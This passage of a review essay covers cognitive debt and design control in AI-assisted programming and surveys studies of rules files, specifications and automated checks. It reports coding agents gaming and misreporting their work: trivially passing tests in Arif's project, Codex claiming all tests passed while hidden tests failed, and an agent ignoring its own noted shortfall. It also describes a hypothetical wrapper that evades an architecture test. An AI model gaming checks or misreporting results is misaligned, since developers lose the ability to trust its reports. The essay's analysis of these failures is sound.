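Naur was writing about understanding that was lost when the people who had it left. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) points out that with generated code, nobody may ever have had that understanding.

The usual name for this problem is now cognitive debt, though researchers use the term in several ways, including for a decline in a person's own thinking skills. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, define it as the gap between what a person or team understands about the software and what they need to understand for their present or future work. Under this definition, not knowing how the invoicing service produces PDF files isn't debt if nobody will ever need to change that.

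*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes cognitive debt from technical debt, which is in the code, and intent debt, which is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons. In the invoicing service, the misplaced queries are technical debt, the developer's inability to explain the late fees is cognitive debt, and the storage rule is intent debt because the developer stated it only in a conversation.

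Storey describes a student team that was building a product quickly and got stuck in the eighth week, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When she looked into it with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She also notes that a team can have this problem with well-structured code. An assistant that structured code better by default would therefore not fully solve the problem.

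Most evidence about cognitive debt at work comes from people's own accounts. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and similar sources by practitioners, who described gaps in understanding that nobody noticed while the tests passed, until someone had to change or explain the code. Many such accounts were responses to a post by Storey, and the researchers deliberately didn't count how often each problem came up. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

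### How well developers understand code they generated

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this directly. Each of their 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with a chat model. For a third, they only read the task description. The researchers then planted errors in all three, such as a reversed condition, and asked the participants to find them:

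| | Written by hand | Produced with the model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |

People understood code they had generated less well than code they had written, but clearly better than code a stranger had written. Memory seems to explain part of the difference. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in methods they had written, and for 34.3% of the errors they found in methods they had generated.

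Generating the code saved about ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds to the later search, so it would take about twenty such searches to use up the saving. But each task involved a single method, and the search came later in the same session, while the code was still fresh in participants' minds. Three participants who saw little difference on such small tasks expected a bigger difference on larger ones. The planted errors were also mistakes in logic, such as a reversed condition, which participants could find without knowing why the method belongs in a particular module.

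People may understand their code less well when they build it with a coding agent than with a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Students who used an agent did substantially worse on questions about their code than those who used a chatbot.

Developers also need to understand the tools in a design. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers working with Anthropic, had 52 developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The library was new to all of them, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster at the tasks and scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz, with the largest gap in questions about finding errors. The paper gives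 the difference in scores as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
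| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have learned more whichever way they worked. Still, two people who generated their code and then asked questions about it did very well, which suggests that developers can have an assistant write their code and still understand it.

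### Whether documents or explanations can replace understanding

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, explanations helped people understand something for themselves. This doesn't show whether a developer needs to understand the program at all if they can ask a model about it whenever they like.

Naur's argument against documents doesn't settle this, because it depends on the claim that nobody can write down how to recognise a similarity. Software now recognises faces without anyone having written down the criteria, and language models also learn similarities from examples. A model might well detect that the reminders page needs the same invoices as the overdue page and that the storage module already has a function that fetches them.

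But the assistant can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. `invoices` has a `paid` column because of an assumption, made in an earlier session, that each invoice would have only one payment. If the developer asks why the column is there, the assistant may answer that it makes the overdue page faster. That's plausible, and it may be a good reason to keep the column. But a developer who accepts the explanation now believes that someone considered the speed of the page, and is less likely to question the column. Storey warns that generating explanations can create the appearance of understanding and make cognitive debt harder to detect. Even an accurate explanation may not be enough to make a program safe to change, as the developer of k10s found.

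Documents can preserve the real reasons for a decision if someone writes them down when making it. But a document may be wrong from the start, like some of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian checked, or go out of date, like the rule about money that Xu and Wu's agents followed. Naur seems right that documents aren't enough on their own. A new developer can learn from a document why the storage rule exists, but somebody still has to judge whether that reason applies to a particular change.

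### Whether strangers can change AI-assisted code

If a program depended completely on its authors' understanding, other people would struggle to change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, one whose plan was published in advance, with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a recipe website of about 2,500 lines of code. About half used AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 new people, who had to extend it without AI.

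Developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.56). In a separate analysis of code from habitual AI users, the later developers were an estimated 12% faster, but the plausible range was from 45% faster to 32% slower. The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to change, though it couldn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

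It also shows that developers who had never met a program's authors could extend it within a few hours, at least when the program was small. This limits how far Naur's argument applies but doesn't contradict it, because he was writing about large systems.

The result provides little evidence about cognitive debt, however, because every developer in the second phase was new to the code. None of the original developers had to change their own code later, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether using AI had left them understanding it less. Borg and colleagues recommend studying cognitive debt next. They ran the experiment in late 2024, and none of the participants gave an autonomous agent the whole task.

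In the first phase, developers without AI moved existing functions from one class to another an average of 1.89 times, compared with 0.21 times for those with AI. (A class groups related data and functions.) Most people in both groups never did this, and one developer did it 19 times, so the averages may reflect a few people who moved functions often. But the difference is consistent with assistants improving code where it is, without changing how the architecture divides it into parts.

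### An owner who couldn't check the design

Arif (2026), in *Eyla*, describes what can happen when the person in charge can't read the code. Arif, who isn't a programmer, wanted a language model that would keep a stable identity when users tried to manipulate it. He spent 12 weeks building it with Claude Code and Cursor and wrote none of the code himself. The original plan was to train an existing model further on about 24,000 examples, which would take four weeks and cost at most $130.

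He spent roughly $700 to $1,100 and ended up with more than 80 Python files and 86 "brain" subsystems built around a smaller model. The training had used none of the 24,000 examples. The finished model's answer to "Who are you?" was that it was doing well. Its answers were indistinguishable from those of the model he had started with.

The code looked professional, with clear names and detailed comments. But the program never called many of its modules, and nobody had connected the memory system to the rest. The tests reported results such as "32/32 PASS" because they checked whether the model produced coherent English, which it could already do before the project began. In each new session, the assistant saw an impressive codebase, assumed it worked and added more.

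Arif had authority and responsibility, since he chose the goal, gave the instructions and paid the bills. But he lacked the knowledge to see that the assistant had replaced his plan. When he had Claude Opus 4.6 audit the code, it found serious defects, including an incorrect formula for measuring training errors. A model can apparently supply some of the missing knowledge, but someone has to think to ask for the audit. This is one person's account of an unusually ambitious project, and an experienced engineer might have failed at it too.

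### What practitioners want to keep for themselves

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion that van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led with 22 people in July 2026 at EuroPLoP, a European conference on software design. The participants broadly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, answer for the results and write the architectural rules. One described a rules document at work that only humans may edit, and another said that "the AI did it" should never be an excuse.

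The participants disagreed about how much a person has to understand to own a design. Some accepted proposals they didn't fully understand as long as any damage would be limited, while others insisted on understanding every decision. The group usually said it depends on how uncertain a decision is and how hard it would be to change later. One participant thought a person could remain responsible for a component without knowing what happens inside it, provided it is contained and its behaviour can be measured from outside.

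This seems a sensible way to divide attention. The invoicing developer could ignore how the service produces PDF files and concentrate on how it decides that an invoice is settled. But ignoring what is inside a part is safe only if someone knows that the parts interact only in the ways they should. A developer who stops reading the web part because "it only displays things" is relying on a rule that the overdue page violates.

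The discussion reflects the views of conference-goers, who probably care more about design than most. Only five of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire rated their own architecture skills as proficient or expert.

*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference among a much larger group, 860 Microsoft developers surveyed in July 2025 about where they did and didn't want AI. They wanted AI to take over the work surrounding their craft but not the craft itself, a pattern the researchers call "bounded delegation". Of the 223 who wrote substantive answers about design and planning, 30.5% wanted help turning a finished design into tasks, and 27.8% wanted a tool that would propose and compare alternative architectures. They generally didn't want it to make the final choice, which one developer called "the part that people should be accountable for". Developers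 took this view even about tasks they thought AI could handle.

These are preferences, and people may behave differently in a coding session. In Anthropic's data, for example, Claude Code users left most decisions about how to do the work to the agent.

### Three positions on how much a developer must understand

Naur and Storey both think people have to understand the software they are in charge of. Naur is stricter, since he thought a program was under control only while the team in charge of it had its theory. Storey says no one person has to understand everything, as long as the team collectively understands enough to change the program safely. She also accepts that developers have always used libraries they didn't fully understand. Neither requires anyone to read every line. Arif's experience supports their view, while the strangers who extended the recipe website show that developers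 can sometimes gain enough understanding when they need it.

In *Read Less, Steer More*, Edward Yang, a programmer who blogs as ezyang, argues that developers should spend less effort reading the code that agents produce and more telling the agents what to write. He is responding to junior developers who asked how to get better at reading that code. Anyone who treats the output as something to review, he says, has already lost. He compares the assistant to "a really fast typist" and says developers should decide how they want the code to look, make the assistant write it that way, and demand a justification for anything that doesn't make sense.

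Yang thinks understanding comes from directing the work closely, because nobody minds reading code they have just written. He advises beginners to read every edit for a while. Oertel and colleagues' results partly support him. Participants understood code better when they had prompted for it than when it was unfamiliar, and those who relied heavily on the model and engaged less with the task understood less. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, finds a related view in public statements by prominent engineers and AI researchers, who expect people to specify goals and constraints while agents write the code. But they also put more weight on checking the results.

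Directing the assistant has two weaknesses as a way of keeping control. The assistant may not follow instructions, as when Kruthof's models broke constraints they could recite. And developers can give instructions only about choices they know exist. The invoicing developer never told the assistant where to put the late-fee rules because the question didn't come up until the rules were already in the web part.

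A third view is that a program's internal structure matters less once an agent can easily rewrite it. It's hard to find anyone who defends this without qualification. In a slide deck, Storey mentions unnamed people who think code may become hidden infrastructure that agents manage. Van Heesch and colleagues' participants discussed whether maintainable code still matters if AI can rewrite whole systems, without settling the question. Haldar makes a narrower argument in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, where he compares cognitive debt to borrowing money. He argues that a startup still looking for customers needs speed more than a pristine codebase, and can reasonably take on debt if it understands the risk.

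This works best for a program that is small, new and easy to check. Suppose an agent could rewrite the whole invoicing service in ten minutes, and the service does 200 things that customers or staff rely on. If checking each one by hand takes two minutes, checking the rewrite would take almost seven hours. A change to a well-separated storage module might affect only ten of those things and take 20 minutes to check. Complete automatic tests would nearly remove the difference, but few projects have tests that thorough. The old invoices would also still be in the database with their `paid` columns, so the new program would still have to deal with the old assumption.

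Naur also preferred rewriting a dead program to reviving it, and agents have made rewriting much easier. But he wanted the new team to solve the problem themselves so that they would come to understand it. If an agent does the rewriting, the developer may understand the new code no better than the old. Someone also has to tell the agent that customers can pay in instalments and that each payment is a separate record. If nobody remembers why that matters, the new version may well start with a `paid` column instead.

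## Methods for keeping control of the design, and how well they work

To keep the next version from starting with a `paid` column, the invoicing developer can write the design decision where the assistant will read it, have a program reject code that breaks it, or watch for violations themselves. Researchers have tested ways of doing the first two, but they have usually measured whether the software works or whether agents follow small preferences, and seldom whether the developer ends up with the intended architecture. Most advice about where developers should focus their own attention is untested.

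### Writing rules for the assistant

In AGENTS.md, the developer might write:

```
- Only files in storage/ may import sqlite3 or contain SQL.
- Other code calls functions in storage/. If none fits, add one there.
- Never store whether an invoice is paid. Work it out from its payments.
```

These rules leave the assistant little to interpret. Zhu et al. and Xu and Wu found that agents usually follow specific rules like these, even where the existing code does the opposite.

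Rules files do much less to help agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files, and on 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance. Files that the agents generated made no significant difference either, and raised costs by 20% to 23%. General descriptions of a project didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. Direct instructions did change what the agents did, though. Agents used uv, a package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't.

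*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, because the agents mostly failed at implementation rather than for lack of knowledge about the project. The evidence on efficiency conflicts. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that median completion time fell by 28.6% when agents had the file. These results are weak evidence about architecture either way, since the overdue page would have counted as a success.

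A rule can do harm when it conflicts with another. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word rules file and had them extend small web services. One rule called for idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request from, for example, charging a customer twice. Another told the agents to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't mention these keys. Three agents left the keys out. Codex added them and scored 67.7% on hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without the file. It scored 100% with an unrelated file of the same length, so the extra text wasn't the cause. Dhuri ran each condition only once, so Codex might resolve the conflict differently another time.

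According to Ghimire and Damian, *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) found that practitioners rated architectural constraints as highly important, but mostly filled their instruction files with low-level rules about workflow and formatting. They also report that *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that rearranging a file didn't change how well agents followed it, but that agents followed it less well as a session went on. Reminders may help only a little, since going back over the brief had a weak and uneven effect on the models in Kruthof's study.

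### Specifying the design first

In specification-driven development, the developer and the assistant agree on written documents before the assistant writes code. GitHub's Spec Kit, a set of templates and commands for this, divides the work into four phases:

1. **Specify:** describe what the program should do and why.
2. **Plan:** choose the technology and the architecture.
3. **Tasks:** break the plan into small pieces of work.
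4. **Implement:** have the agent carry out the tasks.

The developer reviews the result of each phase before starting the next. Reviewing the plan matters most for design control. If the plan wrongly includes a `paid` column, the developer can fix it by editing one sentence. Later, they would have to change a database table and every page that reads it.

Experiments have tested parts of this process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs much closer to the intended architecture when given a plain description of it, and in Yan and colleagues' study, agents reused their own modules more when they had the whole design from the start. But a plan that the agent writes for itself may contain the same assumptions as the code it would have written without one. In SlopCodeBench, requiring a plan first didn't slow the decline in quality. Dente and colleagues found that a detailed specification can also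 reduce the number of working features, and a long plan may become another document that the developer only skims.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes how an engineer uses Claude Code on a company codebase of about 406,000 lines. The engineer has Claude Code start each substantial change with a short specification and a failing test, then write code until the test passes. Claude Code also keeps a folder of decisions, lessons and rejected explanations so that new sessions don't reopen settled questions. The paper includes no comparison to show whether these practices improved the code's structure.

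### Restarting from a rewritten specification

After many corrections, the developer can write down the current design and start a new session from that text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) covers such restarts among techniques for managing context. The best evidence for them comes from Laban and colleagues. The model they tested did much better with a full list of requirements in a new conversation than with the same list at the end of the old one.

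A new conversation isn't enough when the old assumption is also in the code. The rewritten specification has to say what should disappear:

```
Each payment is a separate record. An invoice is settled when its
payments add up to its total, and the business rules decide this.
Remove the paid and amount_paid columns and update everything that
reads them.
```

The developer's earlier corrections lacked the instruction in the last sentence. That instruction is also the riskiest, because the overdue page, the late fees and the bank import all depend on how the program tracks payment. The developer needs tests for all three before the agent starts.

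Throwing away all the code along with the conversation would be a mistake, because a model's coding scores fell on average when Li and colleagues removed its earlier answers. Both experiments used short conversations about small tasks, so the advice to restart halfway through a large project is plausible but unproven.

### Keeping the design outside the conversation

Yan and colleagues built a tool called ProjectGuard to reduce the loss they had measured when a user reveals a design gradually. It works alongside the agent:

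1. After each request, a helper reads the latest exchange and saves what the user has committed to. It stores design choices, implementation decisions and the evidence behind them as separate text files, and edits an existing file when a decision changes.
2. A second helper checks which code files changed and updates a list of the project's files, classes and functions.
3. Before the next request, another component combines the user's requests so far with both records. It writes a brief that tells the agent which commitments apply and which modules to reuse or revise.
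4. If the context window seems to have too little room left for the request, ProjectGuard starts a new session and supplies the records there.

For the payment reminders, the brief could state that only the storage module queries the database and that this module already has a function called `overdue_invoices`.

In the 20 machine-learning projects, ProjectGuard raised Claude Code's average component faithfulness from 2.718 to 3.000 on the four-point scale. With the whole paper at the start, the average was 3.031, so ProjectGuard recovered 90% of the gap:

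(3.000 − 2.718) ÷ (3.031 − 2.718) ≈ 0.90

Of the 371 components, the number that were fully faithful rose from 118 to 181, still slightly less than half. Severe failures, meaning absent or wrong components, fell from 72 to 49.

The 90% figure overstates the method's reliability. It compares averages over all the projects. The median recovery for individual projects was 35%, and three projects got worse. The 90% figure also measures only faithfulness, not the fall in reuse, which caused most of Claude Code's loss. Measured by the combined score, the median recovery was 34%.

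Codex had almost no faithfulness gap, and ProjectGuard made little difference to its faithfulness. But reuse improved on 15 of 19 projects, with a median increase of 55%. Yan and colleagues didn't test the parts of ProjectGuard separately, so the benefit could come mainly from the saved decisions, the list of functions or the restarts.

The first step poses a further difficulty for a developer who is losing control of a design. ProjectGuard records progress that the user has accepted, though not every proposal the assistant makes. If the invoicing developer lets the `paid` column through, it might be recorded as a decision, and the assistant would then treat it as deliberate in later sessions. The developer would have to read the record now and then to prevent this.

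StateHarness (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that records mainly what the agent has learned. The agent keeps notes on its current problem, its findings, the connections it has discovered between files, and approaches that have failed. StateHarness turns these notes into a short brief that the agent can consult as it works. Before the agent changes an interface or deletes a source file, StateHarness searches for other code, tests and documentation that the change may affect. If the agent seems stuck, for example because it keeps rereading one file, a separate session searches the full notes for something the agent overlooked.

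The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code with and without StateHarness. The first three rows of results below come from chains of refactorings, and the others from 37 chains of related bug reports:

| | Without StateHarness | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of refactorings completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Follow-up checks passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Average time | 383 s | 529 s |
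| Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Tests that used to pass and now fail | 16 | 23 |
| Inconsistencies left in the project | 60 | 43 |

The follow-up checks are the most relevant to design, because they show whether the agent updated imports, calls and documentation elsewhere after making the requested change. It got better at updating imports and documentation, but not calls. The gain in completed chains may be only one chain, since the two percentages match 5 and 6 out of 17. Newly failing tests also increased, so better notes don't reliably keep the agent from breaking code that already works.

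An agent may also fail to act on its notes. In one task, the agent recorded that its compression program had missed its targets and might need more calibration, then finished without doing anything about it.

### An architecture test

A program can enforce some rules whether or not the assistant remembers them. Suppose the invoicing code is in a folder called `invoicing`, with the storage module in `invoicing/storage`, and uses Python's `sqlite3` library to reach the database. This test fails if any file outside the storage module imports that library:

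```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path(__file__).resolve().parents[1] / "invoicing"

def imports(file):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text(encoding="utf-8"))):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            yield from (item.name for item in node.names)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.module:
            yield node.module

def test_only_storage_imports_the_database_driver():
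    offenders = [
        str(file.relative_to(ROOT))
        for file in ROOT.rglob("*.py")
        if file.relative_to(ROOT).parts[0] != "storage"
        and any(name.split(".")[0] == "sqlite3" for name in imports(file))
    ]
    assert not offenders, f"Use the storage module instead: {offenders}"
```

The test goes through every Python file, lists its imports, and reports the files that break the rule. The developer should run it once on code that breaks the rule to check that it fails, because if the path in `ROOT` is wrong, the test finds no files and passes.

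The test catches the overdue page if the web part opens its own database connection, because that requires importing `sqlite3`. If the web part instead uses the storage module's connection through `from storage import db`, the test passes even though the query is still in the wrong place. The developer can add a check for that import too, but has to think of it first.

Ghimire and Damian ran into similar limits when they checked dependency rules in open-source projects. They could test only 176 of the 357 rule statements they found. They also examined by hand a sample of 40 rules that the code seemed to follow, and found that their program had missed violations of five of them.

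A check is useful only if someone acts on the result. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later, and architects often changed the description of the architecture to match the code. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject a change without stopping it, from a gate, which blocks the change. This test acts as a gate only if the project refuses any change that fails it. The developer also has to review changes to the test itself, because an agent that can edit the test can add an exception.

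In an older project, the test may fail the first time it runs because the code already breaks the rule. The developer can list the existing violations as temporary exceptions and block only new ones. ArchUnit, the tool for Java projects, has this feature built in.

### Turning corrections into checks

Writing such a test for every correction takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, started with 142 cases from one user's sessions with coding agents in which an agent had done something that the user's corrections ruled out. From some of these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks on matters such as deleting temporary files, following a workflow and keeping to a style. They then gave six models the user's preferences in different ways:

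| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Related memories from earlier sessions | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks during the work | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules didn't help on its own, but checking them did. Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it, much as Kruthof's models did. The 55% is lower than in the experiments where agents nearly always followed the rules file, perhaps because the researchers picked recurring problems, which agents probably handle badly.

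Their tool, TellOnce, automates the whole process. When the user objects, it determines whether the objection should apply to future work and, if so, where. It then compares the new rule with existing ones and prepares a check. The check is a small program if the rule is simple, or a question for a language model if the rule needs interpretation. Before using the check, TellOnce tests it on invented examples labelled by a separate model call. In later tasks, TellOnce can block an action or send work back for revision.

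The researchers tested TellOnce with simulated users. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in 55.5% of its responses when it had the relevant rules as text, and in 39.2% with the full system. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 84.7% to 68.8%. The models' task scores hardly changed. On travel-planning tasks, where the models already followed the written rules fairly well, the full system lowered violations by less than 3 percentage points. Enforcement therefore helped most where the models often broke the written rules, but it still left many violations. None of these results concern architecture.

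*ContextCov* generates checks from the rules file. A model rewrites each rule as a clear, separate statement and classifies it by how it can be checked. Other prompts turn these statements into Python checks that run while the agent works. When the developer edits the file, ContextCov regenerates only the affected checks.

Translating rules automatically can introduce errors. Ghimire and Damian had a model translate written rules into a form that a program could check, and the program flagged 51 of them as broken. People confirmed only 33. In 15 cases, the translated rule didn't match the original sentence or missed an exception. A developer who relies on generated checks should read them, which is easier than reading every change but takes some of the time the checks were meant to save.

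### What checks can miss

An agent can satisfy a check without achieving its purpose. To get past the architecture test, the assistant might add this to the storage module:

```python
def run(sql, values):
    return db.execute(sql, values)
```

The overdue page can then call `storage.run("SELECT number, total FROM invoices ...")`. The web part no longer imports the database library, so the test passes. But the page still contains the query, so it still breaks when the company changes how it stores payments.

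The same thing can happen to tests of behaviour. In 11 of the 36 steps that Codex completed with Dhuri's rules file, it reported that the task was finished and all tests passed, although more than half of the hidden tests failed. Its own tests did pass, but they checked the program it had written rather than the one the task described. A developer who saw only the passing tests would have had no warning. The 11 steps aren't independent examples, because they all came from four projects where an early mistake carried over.

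Developers can write a check for a rule they can state precisely, but some qualities of a design are hard to state that way. An import test can't show whether the storage module is a good boundary, because that depends on what the company will want to change. It also can't show that `overdue` on one page and `late` on another mean the same thing and should share a function, or whether the third constraint's error module has become a place for anything that didn't fit elsewhere. No test of the code shows whether the developer understands it. Developers can ask a language model about most of these questions, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept its answers.

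### Deciding what to look at

The simplest way to direct attention is to decide on a structure before seeing the assistant's. The developer might spend ten minutes listing the program's parts and what each may depend on, then compare the generated code with the list. Two studies support this indirectly. In Lee and colleagues' study, just seeing Copilot's suggestions made students choose more similar names. In Saghi and colleagues' experiment, students who came up with their own ideas produced more varied solutions. But researchers have not tested whether developers who write down an architecture first keep more of it.

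Asking the assistant for several designs is also untested advice. It might make developers less likely to settle on the first suggestion, but three designs from one model can share the same assumption. For example, all three might store whether an invoice is paid instead of working it out from the payments. Asking for one design of each kind would give a more useful comparison, but the developer must already know that this is the important choice.

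Recording decisions has somewhat better support, at least when the assistant reads the record. A useful entry can be short:

```
Decision: work out whether an invoice is settled from its payments.
Reason: customers will be able to pay in instalments.
Rejected: a paid column, which can disagree with the payments.
Reconsider if: adding up payments makes the invoice list too slow.
```

ProjectGuard's results suggest that records like this help an agent keep to a design. Ghimire and Damian also cite a study in which language models were good at detecting violations of recorded decisions when the decision was visible in the code. A recorded reason also lets later developers judge whether a decision still applies. But in a survey of popular projects that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the instructions to agents gave no reason. No one has tested whether recording reasons helps developers stay in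 charge of a design.

Some teams might also rotate reviewers, so that nobody reviews the same agent's work for months. Yu and colleagues found that people approved more agent-written changes as they gained experience, and rotation is a response to that pattern. But their data doesn't show that the reviewers had become careless, and nobody has shown that rotation would help if they had. It could even make things worse, because a new reviewer who doesn't know the storage rule may read the overdue page more closely and still miss the query. It therefore makes sense to rotate among people who know the design. A developer working alone can't use this method.

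Developers have a better-supported reason to review changes while no other agent sessions are running. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people became complacent about automation when several tasks competed for their attention. Their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

### One engineer and 420,000 lines of code

At some point an agent produces more code than anyone can read. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) studied a 12-week project in which one engineer used Claude to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The system came to about 420,000 lines of production code, or 7,000 per working day. Even at 500 lines an hour, reading it all would have taken 14 hours a day.

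The engineer, a software engineering professor and co-author of the paper, deliberately inspected almost none of the code. He set the goals, the architecture and the conditions for accepting work. When something failed, he asked whether agents would keep making the same mistake. If so, he changed the architecture to make the mistake impossible or added a check to catch it.

At first, the developer had other agents audit the code against written rules about which parts of the system could interact. As the project grew, the codebase became too large for an agent's context window. The audits were expensive and gave inconsistent results, and departures from the architecture accumulated. He then wrote a catalogue that listed each part's files, the kind of boundary around it and the checks that applied to it. Ordinary programs that used this catalogue gradually replaced the auditing agents.

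He also found that agents wasted time breaking rules they hadn't been told about. So before an agent started work, software looked up the constraints on the files it was going to edit and added them to the agent's instructions. TellOnce selects relevant rules in a similar way, and both approaches are backed up by automatic checks.

The tests, checks, documentation and tools for the agents came to 1.16 million lines, far more than the product itself, and included 577 checks written specifically for the project. This environment made some big changes practical. In two days, for example, the engineer had agents convert the whole web interface, about 100,000 lines, to the programming language TypeScript, and the project's checks found no defects. But passing a check didn't always mean the result was right. Users reported documents that passed standard accessibility checkers but had lost part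 of their meaning, and the engineer later built more demanding checks.

The project shows that one person can direct the structure of a large system for at least a few months without reading most of its code. It doesn't show whether the structure was good, because nobody compared the system with one built another way or asked outsiders to assess the design. The engineer also helped analyse his own work. He had years of experience and full authority to change the architecture, and someone without either might not recognise which failures need a new rule. Davis and colleagues also report that the work became obsessive, with physical strain and less attention to personal relationships.

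He later used what he had learned on two smaller projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines. They got going faster, but new kinds of failure appeared that the existing checks didn't cover, so someone had to keep noticing what the checks missed. The invoicing developer needs far fewer checks but could use the same approach. The first misplaced query might be a one-off, so it would be reasonable to write the architecture test after a second.
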